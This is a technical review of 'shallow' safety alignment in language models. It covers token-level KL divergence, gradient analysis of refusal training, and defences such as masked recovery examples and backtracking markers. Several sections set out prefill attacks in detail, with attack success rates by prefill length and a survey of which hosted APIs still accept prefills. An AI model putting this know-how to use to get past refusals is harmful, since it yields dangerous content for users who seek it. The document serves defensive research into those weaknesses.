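To find out whether aligned models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token. They first collected a harmful answer to every HEx-PHI request from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. Both models then read the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of that answer, and the researchers computed the KL divergence between their predictions for token *k*. Averaged over the *N* pairs of request and answer, this gives

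$$\overline{D}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,h)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\bigr)$$

In both model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Training had changed the predictions at the start of the answer but left those for most of the harmful continuation close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to human demonstrations, in which refusals come first. Reinforcement learning does little to correct it because it scores the model's own answers, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal. The distribution of gradients across a refusal adds to the effect.

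However, a falling curve also appears on prompts unrelated to safety. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had already found the same decline in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 varied instructions, most of them ordinary. The aligned model's chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", along with safety words such as "cannot" and "sorry".

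Part of the decline probably has nothing to do with alignment. Any answer becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so two models' predictions for the same text tend to agree more at later tokens. Lyu and colleagues measured this predictability on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability that the base model gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

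The KL curve therefore needs a comparison with harmless text. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They repeated the original measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found a divergence of about 1.8 early in the response and 0.5 late. In a separate analysis, they counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. After harmful requests with a harmful opening, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 after the fifteenth. After ordinary instructions, it fell from 30 to 25. Safety thus seems to add to a decline that also occurs with ordinary instructions. The evidence is weak, though, because the second analysis paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned model, and some of the differences may come from the change of version.

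The choice of reference model also affects the measurement. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to answer. When this model is compared with an unaligned model that follows the same procedure, the divergence is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both models differ sharply from the base model starting at the first token, because the base model begins answering at once. Someone who looked only at the opening tokens of the comparison with the base model could mistake this change of format for shallow safety.

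*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. Because the divergence is low on general data, a change in how the model writes everything can't explain the high divergence on safety data.

### How attack success grows with the length of a prefill

A prefill tests the model's behaviour more directly than KL divergence does. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of the harmful answers they had collected and measured how often the resulting output was harmful.

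| Harmful tokens prefilled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

With no prefill the rate was close to zero, so most of the rise comes within the first five tokens. Between 20 and 40 tokens, the rate changes by less than the variation between repeated runs. This pattern would be expected if the model's safety depended mainly on its opening tokens. However, Llama-2-7B-Chat is well short of the extreme case, in which a single token would have raised the rate to 100%. After 40 tokens of harmful text, 43% of its answers still did not receive the top harm score. Some of these may have been late refusals and others weak or incomplete attempts to comply, but the rate does not distinguish between them.

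Random sampling, like a prefill, can get a model past the opening of a refusal. When Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens, the attack success rate on the same requests reached 54.9%. They attribute this to samples that happen to miss the usual refusal. In the version published in 2025, they add that shallowness does not explain every weakness of safety alignment. For instance, if a model fails to notice that a disguised request is harmful, its first token will be wrong for a different reason.

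Later work finds the same weakness in newer models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, and found that attacks succeeded more often with longer prefills. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 25-token prefill cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent model it tested was vulnerable, including models that largely resisted direct requests.

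These rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so an answer that drifted into nonsense would count as a failure to refuse. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm score, so a partly harmful answer would count as safe. The prefills also came from different sources. Across the experiments, though, the change goes in the same direction and takes few tokens.

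### Which services still accept prefills

Researchers can run this test on any model whose weights they have, because they control all the text it reads. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to allow prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once promoted prefilling for harmless purposes such as setting an output format. But Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it on Anthropic's own service or on those of Amazon and Google, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a software framework. A Databricks user, cormierjohn, quotes the error message for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*.

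Other companies still offer the feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a beta setting that makes an answer begin with text the developer supplies. Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, describes the same feature for hosted models including DeepSeek-V3.2. Lists of supported providers can be out of date. For example, LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Anthropic alongside DeepSeek and Mistral without excluding the newer Claude models.

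Removing support for prefills blocks one simple way to get harmful answers, but it doesn't change the probabilities the model has learned. It also prevents outside researchers from measuring a prefill curve for the newest Claude models through the ordinary interface.

### Does a low KL divergence mean that safety is absent?

Low KL divergence at later tokens doesn't necessarily mean that safety stops there. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the base model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.1% and the aligned model gives it 5%, while the relative probabilities of all other tokens stay the same. The KL divergence at that position is only 0.15, less than a third of the late value that Bach and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet if the aligned model had the same 5% chance at every position, it would start to refuse within 40 tokens 87% of the time.

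It is just as easy to read too much into a KL divergence. The measure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so a value of 0.5 could come entirely from different habits with punctuation and lists. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favoured were mostly formatting, punctuation and common words. They recommend looking at individual tokens because averages hide this detail.

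They also tried raising the late divergence directly. As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated a response, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model preferred, in proportion to the strength of that preference. The divergence rose to about 10 early in the response and 6 late, and attack success after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The fall in attack success is more impressive than the rise in divergence, because penalising the base model's preferences is bound to push the two models apart. A model trained to answer everything in French would also diverge from its base model at late positions without being any safer there.

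A model can also detect that an answer is harmful and still keep writing it. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful and harmless answers partway through, inserted the marker tokens that open an assistant's turn, and recorded the model's internal vectors at those tokens. A linear classifier trained on these vectors told the two kinds of answer apart with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Vectors from the last word the model had written worked consistently less well. When the researchers let well-aligned models continue after the inserted markers, most refused more than 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful answer.

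Zhang and colleagues describe this as innate safety that ordinary generation does not unlock. That reading is generous, because the inserted markers put the model back at the start of an assistant's turn, the one place where its training taught it to refuse. The recovered refusals are therefore what we would expect if refusal is shallow. The classifier was trained on labelled examples and may pick up information that the model never uses in choosing its next word. Late in a harmful answer, then, many models still represent the harm but do not usually act on it. Establishing whether a model will refuse at that point requires letting it continue and reading the result. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results of that test agree with the KL curve.

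### Whether the training method makes a difference

Refusal can be concentrated in a few parts of the network as well as in a few tokens. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse, then looked for concentration within the network. They used three training methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples with reasoning about safety before the decision, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

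The researchers measured how far the model's internal vectors for harmful prompts were from those for harmless ones at each layer. In Llama and Qwen, this distance peaked in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several common disguises, the Llama model's attack success rate was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. Over-refusal was high in all three versions, ranging from 34.4% with ORPO to 59.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 6.0% for the base model.

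The training method affects how a model computes a refusal, although the comparison with ORPO is imperfect because the training data differed. ORPO needs pairs of responses, and Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them harmless. The team also compared layers and components rather than token positions. A refusal spread evenly through the network could still depend on the first word of the answer, and only a prefill test on the same models would show whether it does.

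## Why equal token weights still concentrate learning on the first words

Standard fine-tuning gives every response token a weight of 1, which *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes as treating them all as equally informative. But a token's influence on training also depends on how well the model already predicts it. Base models tend to predict the opening of a refusal badly and the rest much better, so training on whole refusals tends to teach the opening more than the end.

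### The gradient on the correct token

A model first gives each token *v* in its vocabulary a score, or logit, *z*ᵥ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The penalty on the correct token *y* is therefore

$$\ell=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to the correct token's logit gives −1 from the first term and *p*ᵧ from the second:

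$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 1 − *p*ᵧ. It also pushes every other logit down in proportion to its token's probability, and these pushes also add up to 1 − *p*ᵧ. A token weight *w* scales both the upward push and the total downward push to *w*(1 − *p*ᵧ).

In an invented example, the answer to the question about the neighbour's email account is the refusal "I cannot help." The base model gives the refusal's four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and all four have the same weight.

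| Token | Probability | Penalty | Gradient size | Share of total gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 64% |
| cannot | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 26% |
| help | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 7% |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3% |

The first token has a quarter of the weight but supplies 64% of the total. The full stop would need a weight of nearly 20 to match it.

These shares change as the model learns. Once the probability of "I" has risen to 0.9, its share drops to 15% and "cannot" has the largest share, at 62%. The gradient thus comes mostly from tokens the model still predicts badly, and when refusal training begins, these are mostly at the start of the response.

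A different loss would change the shares. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of losses for which the push on the correct logit is *p*^α(1 − *p*). The ordinary loss is the limit as α approaches 0. With α = 1, the share of "I" falls from 64% to 5%, because the extra factor of *p* shrinks the push on any token to which the model gives a low probability.

This can help when the model already knows the subject. After fine-tuning on mathematics, one Qwen model averaged 36.5% on five tests with α = 1 and 22.7% with the ordinary loss. On puzzles unlike anything in pretraining, the ordinary loss did better. Li and colleagues also tried dropping all tokens with a probability below 0.2, which worked about as well on mathematics but would remove the "I" of the invented refusal altogether. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) lists two similar methods: DFT,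 which multiplies each token's loss by its current probability, and ProFit, which keeps only tokens above a probability threshold. Going by the arithmetic, if a developer adopts one of these methods for mathematics and adds refusals to the same dataset, the model may hardly learn to start them.

### From one logit to the whole model

Backpropagation starts with the logit gradient, and the layers below could in principle magnify some tokens' gradients and shrink others'. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that the size of the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − *p*. The multiples depend on how much each layer can stretch or shrink a vector. If each of 32 layers could change a vector's length by up to 10% either way, the upper multiple would be several hundred times the lower one.

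Their measurements are therefore more useful than the proof. While training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles by reinforcement learning, they found that each token's gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − *p*. Updating the model on only its least probable tokens (below 0.25) also changed the probabilities of its most probable tokens (above 0.75) more than training directly on the most probable tokens did. If refusals behave the same way, the later words of a refusal may change mainly as a side effect of training on its opening.

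*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that high-probability tokens dominate instead when the model trains on answers from an older version of itself. This reversal comes from clipping, a limit on updates in reinforcement learning that ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

Adding up gradient sizes also leaves out their directions. Gradients from different examples reinforce each other if they point the same way and partly cancel if they don't. Refusals to different requests often share an opening, which should help the opening's gradients accumulate. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) makes this precise for the targets at the first position. If every refusal starts with the same token, the targets have a stable rank of 1, meaning they all lie along a single direction. Varying the first token raises the rank. The paper predicts that the gradients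 will tend to show the same pattern.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence for whole responses. When the researchers replaced helpful answers to harmless requests with refusals, a measure of how strongly gradients concentrate in a few directions rose from 0.29 to 0.57. Shared refusals explained only part of the concentration seen with harmful requests.

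Some of the large gradient is unrelated to refusing. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares the gradients from different target responses in the same model. A fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed string both gave large gradients, while natural responses written for each prompt gave much smaller ones in a nearly unrelated direction. A stock phrase is hard to predict partly because it doesn't address the specific question. Developers can therefore change how strongly a refusal affects the model by rewriting it, without changing the token weights. However, the paper notes that its comparison cannot separate the effects of length, fit to the prompt and predictability.

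### The argument from autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues turn the link between confidence and small gradients into an explanation of shallow alignment. They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that a model tends to carry on in the direction its text has already taken. For a request *x* and a training response *y*, they assume that for any ε > 0 there is a position *t*₍c₎ after which the base model is nearly certain of every next token:

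$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

Every finite response satisfies this condition if it is taken literally, because *t*₍c₎ can lie beyond the last token. The argument works only if the model becomes confident within the first few words. The tests that gave base models a refusal opening suggest that the model soon settles on refusing, but not that it becomes certain of the exact words.

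The second premise is that confident predictions barely respond to training. If the model gives the correct late token a probability above 1 − ε, and a small change in the parameters changes the logits by at most *C* times as much, then the gradient of that token's probability is smaller than *C*√(2ε). Differentiating the loss directly with respect to the logits gives a tighter bound on the loss gradient. With ε = 0.05, the paper's bound limits the loss gradient to about 0.33*C* per late token, while the direct calculation limits it to about 0.07*C*.

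Lyu and colleagues then argue that this stays true during training. The first update mostly changes the opening, so the model remains almost as confident about the later tokens. Their gradients are therefore still small at the second update, and so on. The theorem concludes that after *K* steps of gradient descent, the aligned model's late predictions are within a chosen tolerance ε₂ of the base model's. It assumes limits on the logits' sensitivity (*C*), the curvature of the late predictions (*B*) and the size of the loss gradient (*G*), as well as a small enough learning rate η:

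$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha K G},\qquad \alpha=\max\left\{\frac{C}{\sqrt2},\sqrt{\frac B2}\right\}$$

Here ε₀ is the base model's uncertainty about late tokens. The parameters can move at most *KGη* in total, so the condition limits how far training can take the model. If that distance is short enough, any smooth model's predictions will stay close to where they started, for the opening tokens as well as later ones. Lyu and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the model can learn to open with a refusal within this distance.

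The consistency premise matters because, when it holds, the parameters can move further before the late predictions change. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula allows about 20 times as much movement when the base model is certain of the late tokens (ε₀ near 0) as when it gives them almost no probability (ε₀ near 1).

In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, though, the base models' probabilities for later tokens levelled off around 0.5. At ε₀ = 0.5, the allowed movement is only about 1.4 times that of the model with no confidence at all, so the premise adds very little. In addition, the theorem covers plain gradient descent, but the paper's experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily lead to a small step.

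### What probabilities near 0.5 support

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They add that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where the same thought can continue in many ways.

But the gradient depends on the exact token. Suppose the first token of the 20-token refusal has a probability of 0.02 and the other 19 average 0.5. The push on each token is 1 − *p*, so the later tokens average a push of 0.5, however unevenly their probabilities are spread. The first token gets a push of 0.98, which is nearly twice that average but only about 9% of the total.

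Length causes a similar problem even when the model is much more confident. Qi and colleagues give an example of a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If 320 of those tokens each had a probability of 0.95, their pushes would add up to 16, compared with less than 1 for the opening token.

The effect of a later token's gradient on behavior may matter more than its size. Suppose that after "I cannot", the base model gives "help" a probability of 0.5 and "assist" 0.45. Training on "help" produces a gradient of size 0.5 on its logit, but the added probability comes mostly from "assist". The model learns to prefer one wording and becomes hardly any more likely to refuse. At the first token, the alternatives include "Sure" and "To", so training on "I" changes how likely the model is to refuse.

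The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem's. The opening gets the largest gradient per token and contains most of the information about whether to refuse, while much of the later gradient probably goes into phrasing. To check this directly, researchers could record gradients by position while training a base model on refusals, and separately measure how much probability shifts from one way of refusing to another.

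### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues had offered another explanation in 2025. They argue that training gives later positions too weak a signal, so safety training changes the early predictions and leaves its work on the later ones unfinished. They define the gradient magnitude at position *t* as

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\rVert_2$$

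and give two reasons why it should fall as *t* grows. First, later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through attention. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many loss terms.

The probability the model assigns to the correct token explains why learning concentrates on the first words more simply than position does. A surprising word has a large logit gradient even at position 200. In a transformer, the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers, and a longer context does not by itself make the gradient smaller. All positions also share the same parameters, so early tokens have no separate parameters that could receive extra training. If position alone weakened learning, fine-tuning should also struggle to teach the final line of a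 long mathematical solution.

The paper's evidence comes from predictions rather than measured gradients. It relies largely on "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Some tokens must be base-favored whenever the two models' probability distributions differ, because both distributions add up to 1, so finding them late in an answer doesn't show that learning was incomplete. Bach and colleagues attribute the higher counts early in the answer to conflict between the two models' preferences. They also count it as a sign of success that these tokens became more frequent after their remedy, so the measure cannot distinguish unfinished from finished training.

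The remedy works well on prefilled answers. For each harmful context, Bach and colleagues find the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly relative to the aligned model, and penalise their squared logits. They also train the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes that alignment made. The training data combine 330 harmful requests and answers with school mathematics, which preserves general ability. The table gives the attack success rate on 384 other harmful requests, each with a prefilled affirmative opening.

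| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general benchmarks changed by about a percentage point at most. The improvements are large, but they don't confirm the explanation, because the remedy trains the model in harmful contexts that ordinary refusal data lack. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on recovery examples (refusals that follow the beginning of a harmful answer) reduced the rate to 0.8% without any penalty on tokens the base model favours.

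### Token weights and contexts

It may seem that a developer could fix shallow refusals by raising the weights on later tokens. A weight of 20 on the full stop in "I cannot help." would make its gradient as large as that of the opening "I". But the loss term would still be

$$-w_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and the weight appears only in front. The context, *x* and *y*₍<ₜ₎, stays the same. For the full stop, it is the user's question followed by "I cannot help". The extra weight therefore trains the model to finish a refusal it has already begun.

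| Training choice | Context | Target | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The question | I | Starting with a refusal |
| More weight on a late token | The question, then "I cannot help" | . | Finishing a refusal |
| A recovery example | The question, then the start of a harmful answer | I | Refusing after harmful text |

The formula shows that no choice of weights can turn the second row into the third. The model might still learn to refuse after harmful text as a side effect, since the parameters are shared and training in one context can change predictions in another. But the loss doesn't reward refusing after harmful text if the data contain no such contexts.

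In a recovery example, by contrast, the refusal word can have a large gradient without any extra weight. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.001 after several sentences of harmful instructions, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.999. The larger gradients on badly predicted tokens therefore help the developer once the data includes refusals in these contexts.

### Why training seldom supplies harmful beginnings

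Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse, so human demonstrations lack examples of this. Collecting more ordinary refusals adds new requests to the dataset, but no examples of refusing after a harmful start.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers seldom covers answers that begin harmfully either. Suppose a model begins harmfully in 1% of its answers to harmful requests, and goes on to refuse in 1% of those. Among 10,000 sampled answers, 100 would begin harmfully and only one of those would end in a refusal, so training would have a single example of recovery to reward.

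Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, shows that the gradient is weak for a second reason. Let *h*ₜ be the harm to expect from the full answer, given its first *t* tokens. The gradient of the expected harm is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Bigl[\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The covariance measures how much the choice of next token affects the answer's expected harm. It is zero if every next token leads to the same expected harm. In the numerical example, the only choices are refusing and continuing, and harm is scored as 0 or 1. The push on the opening choice is about 0.0098, while the push on the later choice to recover is about 0.0001, roughly a hundredth as large. The usual KL divergence penalty also keeps the late predictions close to the base model's.

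Young calls the point after which the outcome is settled the harm horizon, and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well developers optimise them. That holds only if the outcome really is settled, which depends on how the model itself would continue. If the model sometimes recovers, training can still reinforce those recoveries. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, did not always comply fully even after a 40-token harmful prefill. For such a model, the gradient from late tokens may be weak but is unlikely to be zero. Young's alternative objective rewards refusal words after harmful beginnings drawn from a separate source, so it changes the contexts as well as the loss.

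Direct preference optimisation does include harmful answers in the training data, as the rejected half of each pair, but it trains the model to make the next harmful token less likely without supplying a refusal to replace it. The gradient on a harmful token's logit is again proportional to 1 − *p*, so at the start of training it is weakest where the model is most likely to continue the harmful answer. The same update raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Partway through harmful instructions, the most likely alternatives will often be other words that continue them.

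## Showing harmful text to a model without training it to write it

Ordinary refusal data never put harmful text before a refusal, so a developer who wants to train a model to refuse after harmful text has to build those examples. But training on harmful text normally teaches a model to write it. Masking the loss on the harmful text can avoid this while keeping the text in the model's context.

### How a recovery example works

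A recovery example combines a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The developer keeps the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, drops the rest and puts the refusal straight after them. Only the refusal carries loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log\pi_\theta(r_j\mid x,\,h_{\le k},\,r_{<j})$$

When *k* = 0, this is an ordinary refusal example. The table shows an example with *k* = 3, where H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the first three tokens of a harmful answer. The last column gives the weights under ordinary prompt masking.

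| Context | Target | Weight in a recovery example | Weight under prompt masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the question | The question's next word | 0 | 0 |
| The question | H₁ | 0 | 1 |
| The question, H₁ | H₂ | 0 | 1 |
| The question, H₁ H₂ | H₃ | 0 | 1 |
| The question, H₁ H₂ H₃ | I | 1 | 1 |
| The question, H₁ H₂ H₃, "I" | cannot | 1 | 1 |

If a developer passes recovery examples to a fine-tuning tool that masks only the prompt, the tool will also train the model on the harmful tokens.

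The text usually changes direction abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence, because the developer has joined two separate pieces.

### What loss on the harmful tokens would teach

Suppose a developer repeatedly builds examples from the same request, harmful answer and refusal. Half the time *k* is 0, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Suppose also that the trained model fits these examples perfectly.

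Without the mask, the target at the first position is "I" when *k* is 0 and H₁ otherwise, so the model would give each a probability of 50% and begin half its answers to the plain request with harmful text. With the mask, only the examples with *k* = 0 contribute to the loss at this position, and their target is always "I".

The examples also conflict at later positions. After one harmful token, the refusal comes next in 1% of the remaining examples, and the other 99% continue with H₂. After *k* harmful tokens, the refusal comes next in 1/(101 − *k*) of the remaining examples.

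| Harmful tokens so far | Chance that the refusal comes next, masked | Chance that the refusal comes next, unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 51 | 100% | 2% |
| 91 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

When the model trained without the mask began a harmful answer, it wrote about 50 harmful tokens on average before refusing. The mask therefore removes the training both to start a harmful answer and to continue one.

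Real training would stop well short of a perfect fit, but it would start in the same direction. An aligned model gives H₁ a very low probability, so the gradient from H₁ is close to the largest possible. Such gradients can change a model quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with complete harmful answers, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Adding refusals to the end of those answers might have limited the damage, but the model would still have trained on the harmful openings.

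The chances in the middle of the table are low because the developer cuts the harmful answer at a random point. If the refusal always began where the harm first became recognisable, a model trained without the mask could learn to stop there, but it would still learn to start harmful answers.

### The first full test of recovery training

Qi and colleagues ran the first full test of recovery examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They collected 256 harmful instructions and paired each with a refusal from the chat model and a harmful answer from a copy of the model whose safety training they had undone. They set *k* to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100.

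Training only on refusals could make the model refuse everything. The team therefore added ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with answers from the original chat model, as an anchor for its normal behaviour. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr]$$

where *x*′ and *y*′ are a harmless instruction and its answer, and α is 0.2. Each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Half the safety examples had *k* = 0, so on average only 8 of the 80 examples in a batch contained part of a harmful answer. Ten passes through the triplets take about 160 training steps.

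| Test on HEx-PHI | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model did more than memorise its training prefixes. The test requests were new, and the harmful answers used as prefills came from a different model. The training also helped against two attacks the examples did not directly cover, though less than against prefills. Divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues had intended.

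General ability fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary requests, so it is a poor test of whether the model now refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The main comparison is between the augmented model and the original chat model, but the augmented model was also trained on extra ordinary refusals. A control trained on the same refusals with *k* fixed at 0 would show how much the harmful prefixes contributed. The prefixes probably account for most of the improvement on prefilled answers, since the original model already refused nearly every plain request and still failed when its answers were prefilled.

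The bigger limitation is that the team further trained a model that was already aligned. Without access to Meta's alignment data, they could not include recovery examples from the start, and they describe their implementation as sub-optimal for this reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already refuse, and it generated the refusals used as training targets. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of training can extend existing refusal behavior to new contexts, but not that recovery examples would work as well in a base model.

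### Recovery with a reset marker

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, started from two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models to follow a harmful beginning with a special reset marker and then a safe answer. The software that serves the model deletes everything up to the marker, so the user sees only the safe answer.

The team cut each harmful answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the part before the cut unsafe, so the reset comes after the text shows some sign of harm. Their fine-tuning loss covers the reset marker and the safe answer but not the harmful beginning.

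Fine-tuning alone hardly helped. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.3% for a model trained without resets. Llama-3-8B wrote the reset marker in only about two of its roughly 50 unsafe answers. Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.6% to 9.0%.

Adding direct preference optimisation (DPO) made a much larger difference. The team built pairs in which the preferred response starts harmfully, resets and ends safely, while the rejected response continues the same harmful beginning. Other pairs discouraged resets in safe answers. With this training, Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model given DPO without resets. When evaluators prefilled an agreeable opening, attack success was 2.6% instead of 85.0% for Llama-3-8B, and 11.6% instead of 50.4% for Gemma-2-2B.

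The DPO stage needs no mask on the harmful beginning. Write *b* for that beginning, *s* for the reset marker followed by the safe answer, and *u* for the rest of the harmful answer. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two responses, and the shared beginning cancels:

$$\log\pi(b,s\mid x)-\log\pi(b,u\mid x)=\log\pi(s\mid x,b)-\log\pi(u\mid x,b)$$

The same term cancels for the reference model, so the loss depends only on what follows the harmful beginning. Unlike masked fine-tuning, this loss also directly lowers the probability of the harmful continuation relative to the safe one.

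Zhang and colleagues got a weak result from fine-tuning alone, whereas Qi and colleagues found a large improvement. Qi and colleagues started with a model that could already refuse, while Zhang and colleagues' base models had to learn refusals and a new marker together. Safety data also made up only about 10% of Zhang and colleagues' training pairs, half the share in Qi and colleagues' batches. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but a masked harmful prefix does not guarantee that a model learns to recover.

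After DPO, the models reset in 50% to 61% of their answers to the harmful prompts, far more often than the baselines gave unsafe answers, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets followed text that was still safe. On these prompts, the resets delayed the first word the user saw by about a second, but the models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

Developers can also train a model to repair only the harmful passage. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model writes a backtrack marker, copies the harmful passage, writes a replacement marker and then gives a corrected version. The loss excludes the passage where it first appears but includes the copy, so the model is trained to write the harmful text when quoting it for correction. Copying takes time, and *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) avoids it by using a marker that shows how far to go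 back.

### Is there evidence that the mask helps?

Researchers usually mask the harmful part in this kind of work. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* describes masked fine-tuning as typical of reset methods, and Zhang and colleagues left the harmful beginning out of the loss for the usual reason, to avoid making it more likely. But no published experiment appears to have tested this reasoning by training the same model on the same recovery examples with and without the mask.

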